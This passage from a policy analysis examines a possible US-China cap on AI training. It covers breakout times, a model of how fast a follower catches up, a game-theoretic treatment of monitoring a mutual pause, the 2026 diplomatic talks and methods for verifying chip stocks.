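China's best chance would be to start faster and use a larger share of its chips. In the table, the United States assigns a tenth of its chips to a run of 10^27 FLOP, which takes 21 days.

| Share of China's stock assigned | Chinese training time | Head start China would need to tie |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 days | 124 days |
| 20% | 72 days | 52 days |
| 30% | 48 days | 28 days |
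| 50% | 29 days | 8 days |
| 70% | 21 days | None |

If lawsuits delayed the American project for 55 days, as long as Truman's steel seizure case took, China could win using a fifth of its chips. Using a tenth, it would still lose by more than two months. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a 12-day head start would be enough for China to win even with a tenth of its chips.

A cap might narrow the difference in how much control each government has over its AI industry. Under MIRI's draft treaty, both governments would have lists of all large clusters and legal authority over them, so American officials would need fewer new powers for a breakout and Chinese officials would have less trouble locating chips.

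### What the other side would see

American decisions tend to leak. Bloomberg reported the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic on the day of the meeting and published the secret June letter four days after the government sent it. An equivalent Chinese decision could stay secret much longer.

Taking chips from customers would be harder to hide in either country. If half of a cloud company's computers suddenly became unavailable, thousands of businesses would notice. A government that took only a tenth, or used idle chips, might be able to explain the missing capacity as a shortage.

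| Step | What China could see in the United States | What the United States could see in China |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Leaks, emergency declarations | Probably very little |
| Taking chips | Cancelled rentals, higher prices | Slower apps, cancelled rentals |
| Gathering researchers | Resignations, sudden job moves | Missed conferences, cancelled travel |
| Sharing methods | Perhaps an announced industry agreement | Fewer published papers |
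| Opposition | Lawsuits, hearings, protests | Rumours, dismissals |

When scientists stop publishing on a subject, their silence can be a clue to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

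## Would a shared cap preserve the American lead or help China catch up?

A shared cap would probably preserve the American lead for a while and then let China close most of the gap. How quickly would depend on what the two countries agreed to limit. A limit on the size of training runs would help Chinese models catch up but leave the United States with far more chips. An equal limit on chip stocks would eliminate the American lead in chips and gradually reduce the lead in models. Only a ban on research seems to have much chance of keeping Chinese models behind for many years, and only if existing American methods stayed secret.

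### The argument that a cap freezes the lead

If both countries stopped improving their models on the same day, the United States would keep its lead, which in late 2026 is between three and ten months. A low ceiling on training would make that lead hard to close, because companies could keep their existing models but couldn't train new ones on the same scale. Under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a Chinese company couldn't legally repeat the training run that produced Kimi K3.

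The American advantage in chips would also remain if the cap allowed companies to keep running their models. Parrack argues that even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched only that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for running models, or 8.5 units to China's half unit for every unit China started with.

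Some people on both sides expect a slowdown to preserve the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work without giving up that lead. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the lead. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who see the American calls for a slowdown as a way to contain China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to reject any deal that leaves China permanently in second place.

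### The argument that a cap helps China catch up

The largest American advantage is in chips, and a cap would stop American companies from using it to train bigger models. CSIS argues that a country's total stock of chips matters less than whether it can gather enough of them for one leading laboratory. It thinks China can already match training runs on about 100,000 chips and might keep up as clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000. But if current trends continue, a leading run in 2030 would need millions of chips. A cap that stopped runs from growing could therefore take effect just before China became unable to compete.

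Meanwhile, American methods would continue to reach China through published papers, departing employees, distillation and theft. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal most of it overnight. Chinese factories would improve too. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage or making it easier for China to catch up. Even Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, accept much of this argument. They list among the treaty's downsides that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

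American politicians often make a weaker version of the argument. According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Qi reports a similar remark by House Speaker Mike Johnson, and *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the point in its title. Bessent's objection applies to a pause that China doesn't join, whereas critics of a shared cap have to show that China would gain even if it complied.

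The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that even a unilateral slowdown by American companies would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. American companies could also use the time to improve their security, so the United States might end up with a larger lead.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan turns this disagreement into a simple model. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods from the leader. Its own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, called a. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, called δ:

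> follower's monthly progress = a + δ × gap

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed until it reaches zero. The time this takes is:

> catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × gap at the halt ÷ a

So u is the ratio of diffusion to own research on the day the leader stops. Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead on some scale of capability, diffusion closes about 13.3 percent of the gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points. Then u is 3.9. The follower starts out gaining 16.7 points a month, so it is six months behind in the ordinary sense. But it needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less and less left to copy:

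| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

A leader that halted for a year would lose more than two-thirds of its lead in the first six months, so it would spend most of the year only slightly ahead.

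The table uses the version of Gan's model in which the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed. In the full version, research accelerates as models improve and compute grows. Under those assumptions, the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion.

These numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates of the United States and China. Gan assumed, rather than found, that a six-month lead lasts 12 months. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, which guessed that the American lead was four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then chose a rate of diffusion to fit them. The implied share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion is sensitive to the size of the lead. With a 12-month catch-up time, it would be 94 percent for a four-month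 lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

Scher and colleagues give a shorter estimate, that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. Gan's model gives the same figure if a follower six months behind keeps pace entirely through its own research, with no diffusion. So the difference between six months and 12 is partly a disagreement about how much China depends on American discoveries.

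Judging by the chip figures, 12 months is probably too long. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute. The follower in the main scenario does its own research as fast as the leader would with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. China has about 14 percent of the American chip stock, which by the same rule would give it about 38 percent of the American research speed. In Gan's results, a similar follower needs 9.1 months at 27 percent of the leader's speed and 7.6 months at 42 percent, so China would need about eight months. This estimate is rough because the two countries may use different shares of their chips for research.

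Catching up also wouldn't necessarily mean winning. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the halted leader. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after it restarts. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. China's research is probably faster than that, so China might keep more of its gains.

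A leader could also slow down without stopping. Gan shows that the follower never overtakes if the leader advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the example, that minimum speed is 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of the follower's initial speed. At that speed, the gap would shrink towards zero but never close. At twice that speed, the lead would settle at about a quarter of its original size.

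### Why catch-up time falls while the gap stays the same

In a mutual pause, both countries stop research on more capable models and stop adopting better methods. If both comply, the gap between them stays fixed. But they can keep adding chips, so the later a country started cheating, the faster it would progress.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After a year there would be four times as much of it, and by the square-root rule the follower's own research would be twice as fast. Diffusion would start at the same rate as before, because the gap hasn't changed. In the full model, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The leader would look just as far ahead but have less than half as long to react. (Gan uses these times in a separate analysis of when two countries would agree to a pause.)

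China's chip stock may not grow that fast. The table applies the simple formula to other cases, including one in which China starts with 2 million H100e and adds the 1.1 million a year that its own companies make.

| China's compute during the pause | Catch-up time at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 12 months | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Grows by 1.1 million H100e a year | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.9 |
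| Stays the same | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| Falls by a fifth each year as chips wear out | 12 months | 12.7 | 13.4 |

The decline Gan describes therefore depends mostly on how many chips China can add. If China had to rely on its own factories at their 2026 rate, it would lose only about two months of catch-up time in two years. Large imports or a rapid expansion of Chinese memory production would bring the figures closer to those in the first row.

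### What each rule would do to the lead

A shared cap could limit training runs, chip stocks, research or chip production. Each limit would affect the American leads in models and chips differently.

| Rule | Lead in models | Lead in chips | Mainly favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on run size only | Shrinks | Remains, and probably grows at first | China in model quality, the United States in running models |
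| Equal limit on chip stocks | Shrinks | Disappears | China |
| Ban on research into better methods | Lasts for years if existing methods stay secret | Unaffected | The United States |
| Halt to chip production | Little direct effect | Stays at about 7 to 1 | China at first, the United States if Chinese factories would have caught up |

**A limit on run size.** If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, the United States in the earlier example could finish a run of that size after 81 days and China after 205. Once both had done so, American companies could no longer get ahead by training a larger model. They would need better methods, which their extra chips would help them find. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory's 3.5-to-1 compute advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast.

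But gains from better methods might also hit a ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods help only if there is enough training compute to use them. Suppose capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, and quality above the level of compute adds nothing. With both sides' compute capped at 100, a leader whose methods score 80 has a capability of 8,000, and a follower whose methods score 40 has 4,000. As their methods improve, the leader reaches the maximum of 10,000 first, and the follower later catches up.

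If the cap were much lower, new training runs couldn't match the best existing models at first, but they eventually could if research continued. At the threefold yearly improvement estimated by Scher and colleagues, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match Kimi K3 after about three years. Matching an American model trained with ten times as much compute as Kimi K3 would take about two years longer.

That threefold rate may be too high for small runs, since the largest efficiency gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore warns that limits on compute may slow progress in methods. Barnett thinks caps alone are unlikely to slow it much, because so many innovations need only a few chips. The two findings are compatible because Barnett counted innovations, and a few that depend on scale could account for most of the improvement. A low cap would probably slow research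 a lot but not stop it.

The lead would also last longer in some uses of AI than in others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes between tasks on which performance has an upper limit and tasks on which it can keep improving. On a test with a maximum score, a country with fewer chips eventually catches up if its hardware and methods keep improving. Where performance has no limit and more compute always helps, the country with more chips can stay ahead. A cap on run size would make training equal, but the United States could still let its models think for longer on each problem and run many more of them.

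The United States could also break out faster, because it would hold most of the unused computing power. The AI Futures Project compares this unused power to "dry tinder", since it could drive very rapid progress once an agreement collapsed.

**An equal limit on chip stocks.** If each country could keep only 100,000 H100e, the American lead in chips would end as soon as the limit took effect. The lead in models would fade more slowly. If both countries continued their own research at the same speed, China would still gain from diffusion, while the United States would have little to learn from China. At the example's rate of diffusion, the gap in models would halve about every five months and fall to a fifth of its original size after a year.

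China would also be a much more dangerous rival if the United States then paused. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind the leader, with equal compute and no diffusion, catches up in 4.4 months. The United States would keep more of its advantage if the stocks were too small for anyone to test new methods properly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers would then focus on making better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

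An unequal limit could preserve the American lead. For example, if each country had to cut its stock of chips by half, the United States would still have seven times as many as China.

**A ban on research into better methods** would in theory favour the leader most, because it would stop the follower from discovering what the leader already knows. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a compute limit needs such a ban, since better methods and data would otherwise keep improving models. He guesses that outlawing the research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

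If China's own research slowed by that much in the simple model, its catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 28–45 months. Most of the lead would still disappear in the first year, falling from 100 points to about 20, because existing American methods would continue to spread. A ban on new research therefore preserves a large lead only if China also can't obtain or use what American companies already know. Gan's version of a mutual pause assumes this, since it forbids both countries from adopting better methods.

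In Gan's model, keeping secrets is at least as useful as restricting chips. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3. In practice, chips may be easier to control than ideas, and Gan doesn't estimate what either policy would cost.

Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

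Under a halt to chip production, the American advantage would stay at about 7 to 1 if neither country added chips and both stocks wore out at the same rate. If production continued, the chips made in 2026 alone would raise that advantage to about 10 to 1, leaving aside smuggling and wear. In the short run, a halt would therefore keep China from falling further behind.

Over a longer period, a shared cap could protect the American lead. Chinese factories are growing from a very low base, and a halt would stop them from closing the gap in the 2030s. Together with a ban on research, it would also block the better hardware and better methods that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* says a country with restricted compute needs to catch up.

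The way a cap is enforced could matter more than any of these limits. Plan A would make all AI research public, partly so that each country can see what the other is doing. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this would leak algorithmic secrets, but considers the leak more acceptable in an international deal than in an American slowdown. Methods would spread almost immediately, so both countries would use the same ones under the same cap. The American lead in models would then last only until China trained models that reached the cap.

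## How do unequal breakout windows affect each side's willingness to agree?

Unequal breakout times give each country a different reason to hesitate to agree. China, the slower country, might have no time to respond to an American breakout. The United States could respond to a Chinese one more easily, but it would give up more by stopping. In Gan's economic model, a clear leader and a distant follower could keep a deal going longer than two near-equals could. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, though, so the model's dates aren't forecasts. In their 2026 talks, the two governments agreed to discuss AI risks and warn each other about serious incidents, but announced no limits on compute.

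### What each country would fear

In the earlier example, where each country needed 90 days to carry out a response, the United States had up to 115 days to notice a Chinese breakout, while China had no time to notice an American one. Better inspections wouldn't fix that, so China would want the United States to give up chips as well, or want a faster way to hit back, such as cutting off rare earths.

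The United States would have more time, but also more to lose from the cap itself. If American officials expect to win the race, stopping means giving up a likely victory, while China would give up a race it would probably lose. That should make China more willing to sign. But a country that expects to do badly in an open race also gains more from cheating successfully, so China's willingness to sign wouldn't necessarily make it more reliable than the United States.

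### The payoffs in Gan's game

Gan turns these considerations into a game between a leader and a follower. Each country has promised to pause, and each secretly decides whether to keep its promise. The table shows what a country gets:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan derives these numbers from assumed payoffs and probabilities. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control over advanced AI is worth another 4. If one country breaks out and the other does not respond, the first gets full control. Otherwise, the two share control equally. The chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe is 90 percent if both pause, 80 percent if one advances and 60 percent if both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

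> Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
>
> Unanswered breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
>
> Race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
>
> Waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival also advances. Without monitoring, both countries therefore race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both held back.

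Monitoring can change this if a country that catches its rival cheating in time restarts its own programme. The cheating country then gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because the other country gets 1.0 from racing but only 0.6 from waiting.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Suppose inspectors catch a breakout in time with probability q. Cheating is then worth 1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q) on average, and complying is worth 2.5. Cheating is worth less than complying once q exceeds 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. Inspectors can miss two breakouts in three and still deter cheating, because a side caught cheating loses most of the deal's value.

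Gan assumes that evidence of cheating turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding in a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that to reach 32 percent, the countries need:

> m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

With a 12-month window, this is about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. If the window halves, the monitoring has to double.

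The other condition is that the monitoring can't cost too much. It costs each country 27 × m in the model, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Neither country would accept a deal that costs more than it gains:

> m ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556

Monitoring can deter cheating without its burden exceeding the value of the deal only if 0.383 ÷ w is at most 0.0556, where w is the breakout window in months. The window must therefore be at least 6.9 months.

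### Why the deal runs out

In Gan's main example, the follower's catch-up time gives the leader a window of 12 months at the start of the pause. The window then shrinks as chips accumulate, so deterrence gets more expensive:

| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
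| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The breakout window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, cooperation is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from a race. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but both governments would refuse to pay for the inspections.

The date is sensitive to the cost of monitoring and to how long the leader needs to restart after it discovers a breakout:

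| Cost of monitoring | Immediate restart | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| As in the example | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Twice as much | Never possible | Never possible | Never possible |

At the cost assumed in the example, each month of bureaucratic delay shortens the agreement by about four months. The countries could also make the agreement last longer by making cooperation more valuable. Gan calculates that it would last until month 25.5 if they committed to the same amount of safety research and checked that both did it. This assumes that verifying the research adds little to the cost.

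### Near-equals find agreement harder

Gan finds that equals agree less easily, even though neither has a lead to protect. A follower that relies on copying slows down as the gap closes, but one that does more of its own research keeps speeding up as it adds chips.

If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring (12 ÷ 4.4), which is more than either country would pay for, so an agreement couldn't start unless monitoring became cheaper. At half the cost, the minimum window for an agreement would fall to about 3.4 months, and 4.4 months would be long enough.

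Gan also calculates how large a lead a leader such as the United States would need before it could sign an agreement. If the follower does all its own research, the minimum lead is 11.6 months against a rival with equal compute, 7.3 months against one with half as much and 4.9 months against one with a quarter. By the same formula, the minimum against a rival with a seventh as much, roughly China's position, would be about three and a half months. It would be higher if China also copied American methods. Estimates of the American lead in late 2026 range from three to ten months, so it is unclear whether the United States has enough.

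When the countries are equal in capability too, the problem changes. Any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once, so there is no catch-up time to measure. The answer depends on how large a lead a country would need before the other could no longer recover. Suppose a lead is decisive once a secret programme has made as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first year. With research capacity doubling every year, the window after d months of pause is:

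> window = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d ÷ 12)) months

It starts at 12 months and falls to 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. Cooperation then lasts until month 12.4, compared with month 18.9 for the leader and follower in the main example. If six months of full-speed progress were enough for a decisive lead, the two equal sides could never agree.

### What this implies for different caps

With the eight-month catch-up time estimated earlier for China, the window would start much closer to the minimum of 6.9. But it might shrink more slowly, because China may not add chips as fast as Gan assumes. The table combines Gan's results with the simple catch-up formula from the previous section and assumes that the American side of the deal never becomes the weak point.

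| China's catch-up time at the start | Its compute doubles every six months | It adds 1.1 million H100e a year | It adds no chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 19 | About 10 years | No expiry |
| 8 months | About month 4 | About month 10 | No expiry |

These figures are rough, but the last column doesn't depend on their exact values. A cap that stops new chips would keep the window from shrinking, but a cap on training runs alone would not, and with a catch-up time of eight months, a training-only cap might last less than a year.

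An equal limit on chip stocks would keep the breakout window from shrinking over time, but it would also give China as much compute as the United States, which cuts the starting window to about 4.4 months. On Gan's numbers, the easiest deal to sustain would freeze both countries' chip stocks where they are. That would leave China with about a seventh of the American total, so China would have the most reason to refuse.

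### Unequal stakes

The payoffs above assume that each country would end up with half the control if they raced. A leader with a head start would probably expect more. Suppose it would win 55 percent. The follower's share of control falls to 45 percent both in a race and under the agreement, so cooperation is worth 2.32 to it instead of 2.5, and a race is worth 0.88. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2. The follower has more to gain by cheating and less to gain by complying, so the deal needs a longer window:

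| Leader's share of control | Minimum window | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5.4 months | 25.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| 55% | 8.9 months | 10.8 |
| 60% | 11.2 months | 2.9 |

An American lead therefore gives the United States longer to react to a Chinese breakout, but it also makes the agreement less attractive to China. Gan doesn't link these two effects, so the model doesn't show which would be stronger. The second effect supports Salib's expectation that Beijing would reject a deal that kept it permanently in second place. It also suggests that the United States could make an agreement more durable by giving China a larger share of the benefits than China expects to win in a race.

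### How far to trust the model

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and calls the other payoffs illustrative too. The results depend heavily on the numbers chosen. In the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses for the technical part of the model, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, double the figure in the game. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would do better to stay paused, and because the follower would know this, no amount of monitoring would deter it. A threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation lasts from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version with a 28 percent risk, the deal collapses almost immediately because cooperation is worth too little. An agreement therefore seems to need governments that fear a race enough to value cooperation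 but would still be willing to restart one.

Gan pays less attention to the leader's own breakout, assuming that the follower has 12 months to discover it. If that window also shrank as chips accumulated, cooperation would end at month 12.4 in one version and still end at month 18.9 in another, depending on how much progress the leader needs for a decisive lead. This is a serious gap for the United States and China, because China's window is probably the shorter one. In the earlier example, China had no window with a 90-day response, so no amount of spending on monitoring could deter an American breakout.

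The game also treats a country as beaten once its rival passes it, even though in Gan's simulation the overtaken leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced AI first. That makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use its better model for cyberattacks before the other caught up. If only the final winner matters, the follower would have much less reason to break out, since the leader still wins in this simulation.

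A more basic problem with deterrence as a standard is that, at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That may be acceptable if both governments calculate as Gan assumes, but officials usually have to plan for a rival that miscalculates. To limit a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent with a 12-month window, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times as many as either would pay for.

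Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the two countries are equally easy to watch. American decisions leak more than Chinese ones, so the United States would probably need more inspections in China than China would need in America. Gan also counts the money that inspections cost but not the military secrets they might expose. Including that risk would make agreement harder. Repeated negotiation, which Gan also leaves out, could make it easier, because a country that wants the next deal has a reason to honour the current one.

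### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Actual negotiations are at a much earlier stage. After a September summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

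A false alarm may have helped bring this about. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, cites a CNN report that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in the spring, after an AI-generated analysis wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. CNN published the story two days before American and Chinese negotiators met in New York. Wang infers a connection from the dates, but neither government has confirmed one.

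Neither Trump nor Xi wanted to go further. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mainly wanted to use the next round of talks in Shenzhen to exchange methods for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel.

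Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced tighter controls on chips and remote computing. The two governments described the results differently. Trump said he and Xi had agreed to set common AI safety rules, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. In Xinhua's Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, but the account doesn't mention common rules or limits on compute. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the leaders agreed that AI shouldn't launch major military operations on its own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

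None of these measures requires either country to slow down, which is probably why they were possible. Under a future cap, officials could still use an incident channel to ask about suspicious activity before restarting their own programme. But the channel would do little to expose a secret breakout, because it relies on governments to report their own problems.

### American arguments against signing

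In November, Bessent argued mainly that American laboratories must keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. He also said the competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. In effect, he favours rules on how the two countries use AI but rejects limits on how fast they develop it.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues more broadly in *AI Dialogue with China: Talk, But Don’t Sign Anything* that the United States should talk to China about AI without signing agreements. It gives two historical warnings. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and started building warships without limits, after the other members had spent years planning their navies around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly built one of the largest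 biological weapons programmes in history.

The naval example may understate the danger for AI. Battleships take years to build, so Japan's rivals had time to respond, whereas an AI breakout might take a few months. The biological example is weaker evidence against a compute cap, because the convention had no inspectors. R Street replies that a compliant AI research programme looks the same as one that cheats, which is a fair point. It also argues that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage that inspectors could measure, but it considers only a model's parameter count. Inspectors can count chips and estimate training FLOP, so most proposals limit those instead.

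Some Americans want the talks to go further. Before the September meetings, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, proposed a joint working group on slowing AI development and a shared definition of the threats that would justify it. It argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other if both fear losing control of AI. In Gan's terms, that fear raises the value of cooperation relative to racing. The final agreement included the incident channel that the article recommended, but no commitment to discuss pacing.

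### Chinese conditions

Chinese statements put more emphasis on who sets the rules. In early September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that observers widely read as China's conditions for the talks. According to the Center for American Progress, CCTV asked the United States to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and to show first that any rules would also bind American companies. The Center also mentions a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This proposal seems to be the closest either side has come to discussing limits, and it covers dangerous capabilities rather than compute.

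*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, set out three aims for the November dialogue: to agree on what counts as a major risk, to decide which incidents the two countries must report and how quickly, and to involve more countries in AI governance. It also called for consequences if a government failed to report. This is a stronger commitment than the hotline the White House described, but it would still leave both countries free to train any AI model they liked.

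Wang reports that the unresolved dispute was over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. China insisted on reciprocity so that Washington couldn't define the threshold alone. The same dispute would return under a compute cap, since somebody would have to decide whether an unexplained cluster of chips was a violation. Michelle Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the US trade representative had kept chip export controls off the agenda, and that they remained a point of conflict in Shenzhen.

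The two sides may also disagree about how unequal they are. Wang writes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost disappeared, citing a test in which users preferred the American model only 55 percent of the time. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. Both could be right, because Wang is talking about models and Bessent about chips. But Chinese officials who shared Wang's view would see little reason to accept anything less than equal terms, which American officials who shared Bessent's view would see little reason to offer.

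A more modest next step might avoid that argument. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published by the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November 2026, Gilad Abiri suggests that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could apply such requirements to its own companies, which would partly meet CCTV's second condition, and neither would have to reveal how many chips it has.

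## What would each side need to verify about the other?

The United States would mainly need to verify how many chips and chip parts China has, while China would mainly need to verify what American companies are doing with theirs, because the two countries' fastest routes to a breakout differ. The United States could switch a tenth of its roughly 14 million H100e from serving customers to training. China, with about 2 million, would have to commit a much larger share, use hidden chips or make new ones. Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately if both governments let them in, but the equipment for checking how chips are used was still at the pilot stage in 2026.

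### What the United States would ask

| Subject | Method | What it can show | Ready in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared and smuggled chips | Declarations, sales records, site visits | Where large batches went, but little about chips resold in small lots | Yes, with access |
| Output of Huawei, SMIC and CXMT | Inspectors at factories | How many processors, memory stacks and finished chips leave each plant | Yes, with access |
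| Stockpiled parts | Suppliers' records, warehouse visits | How much China bought, and some of what is left | Partly |
| Staff of a covert project | Interviews, whistleblowers | That a project exists, if somebody talks | Yes, but unreliable |

China would declare its chips first, but the United Nations brief warns that self-reporting can't replace outside checks. Under Plan A, inspectors would visit the largest data centres and trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

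Records are least useful for smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At the price in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 750 H100e, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Inspectors would find more smuggled chips if Chinese owners came forward, but they would probably want a promise that they could keep them.

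*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes factory inspections to establish how many new chips each plant makes. Inspectors would do better to count finished chips than to calculate output from the number of wafers, because the calculation depends on the share of chips that work. If half of Huawei's chips worked and inspectors thought 45 percent did, they would underestimate its output by a tenth, or 88,000 H100e a year at the 2026 rate.

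Parts are harder to track because they are small and may already be in finished chips. Making enough Huawei 910Cs to match 500,000 H100s would take about 6.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, half of what China accumulated before the US controls. Inspectors could use Samsung's records to see how many stacks it sold, but they would need Huawei's production records to work out how many remain.

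A covert project also needs people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Inspectors could start with China's list of AI experts who need permission to travel. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a right to interview staff. It also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, though no member has ever done so.

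Scher also suggests rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for their families. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. But a Chinese engineer who exposed a state project would take a much greater risk than most American whistleblowers, so the same reward would probably produce less information from China.

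### What China would ask

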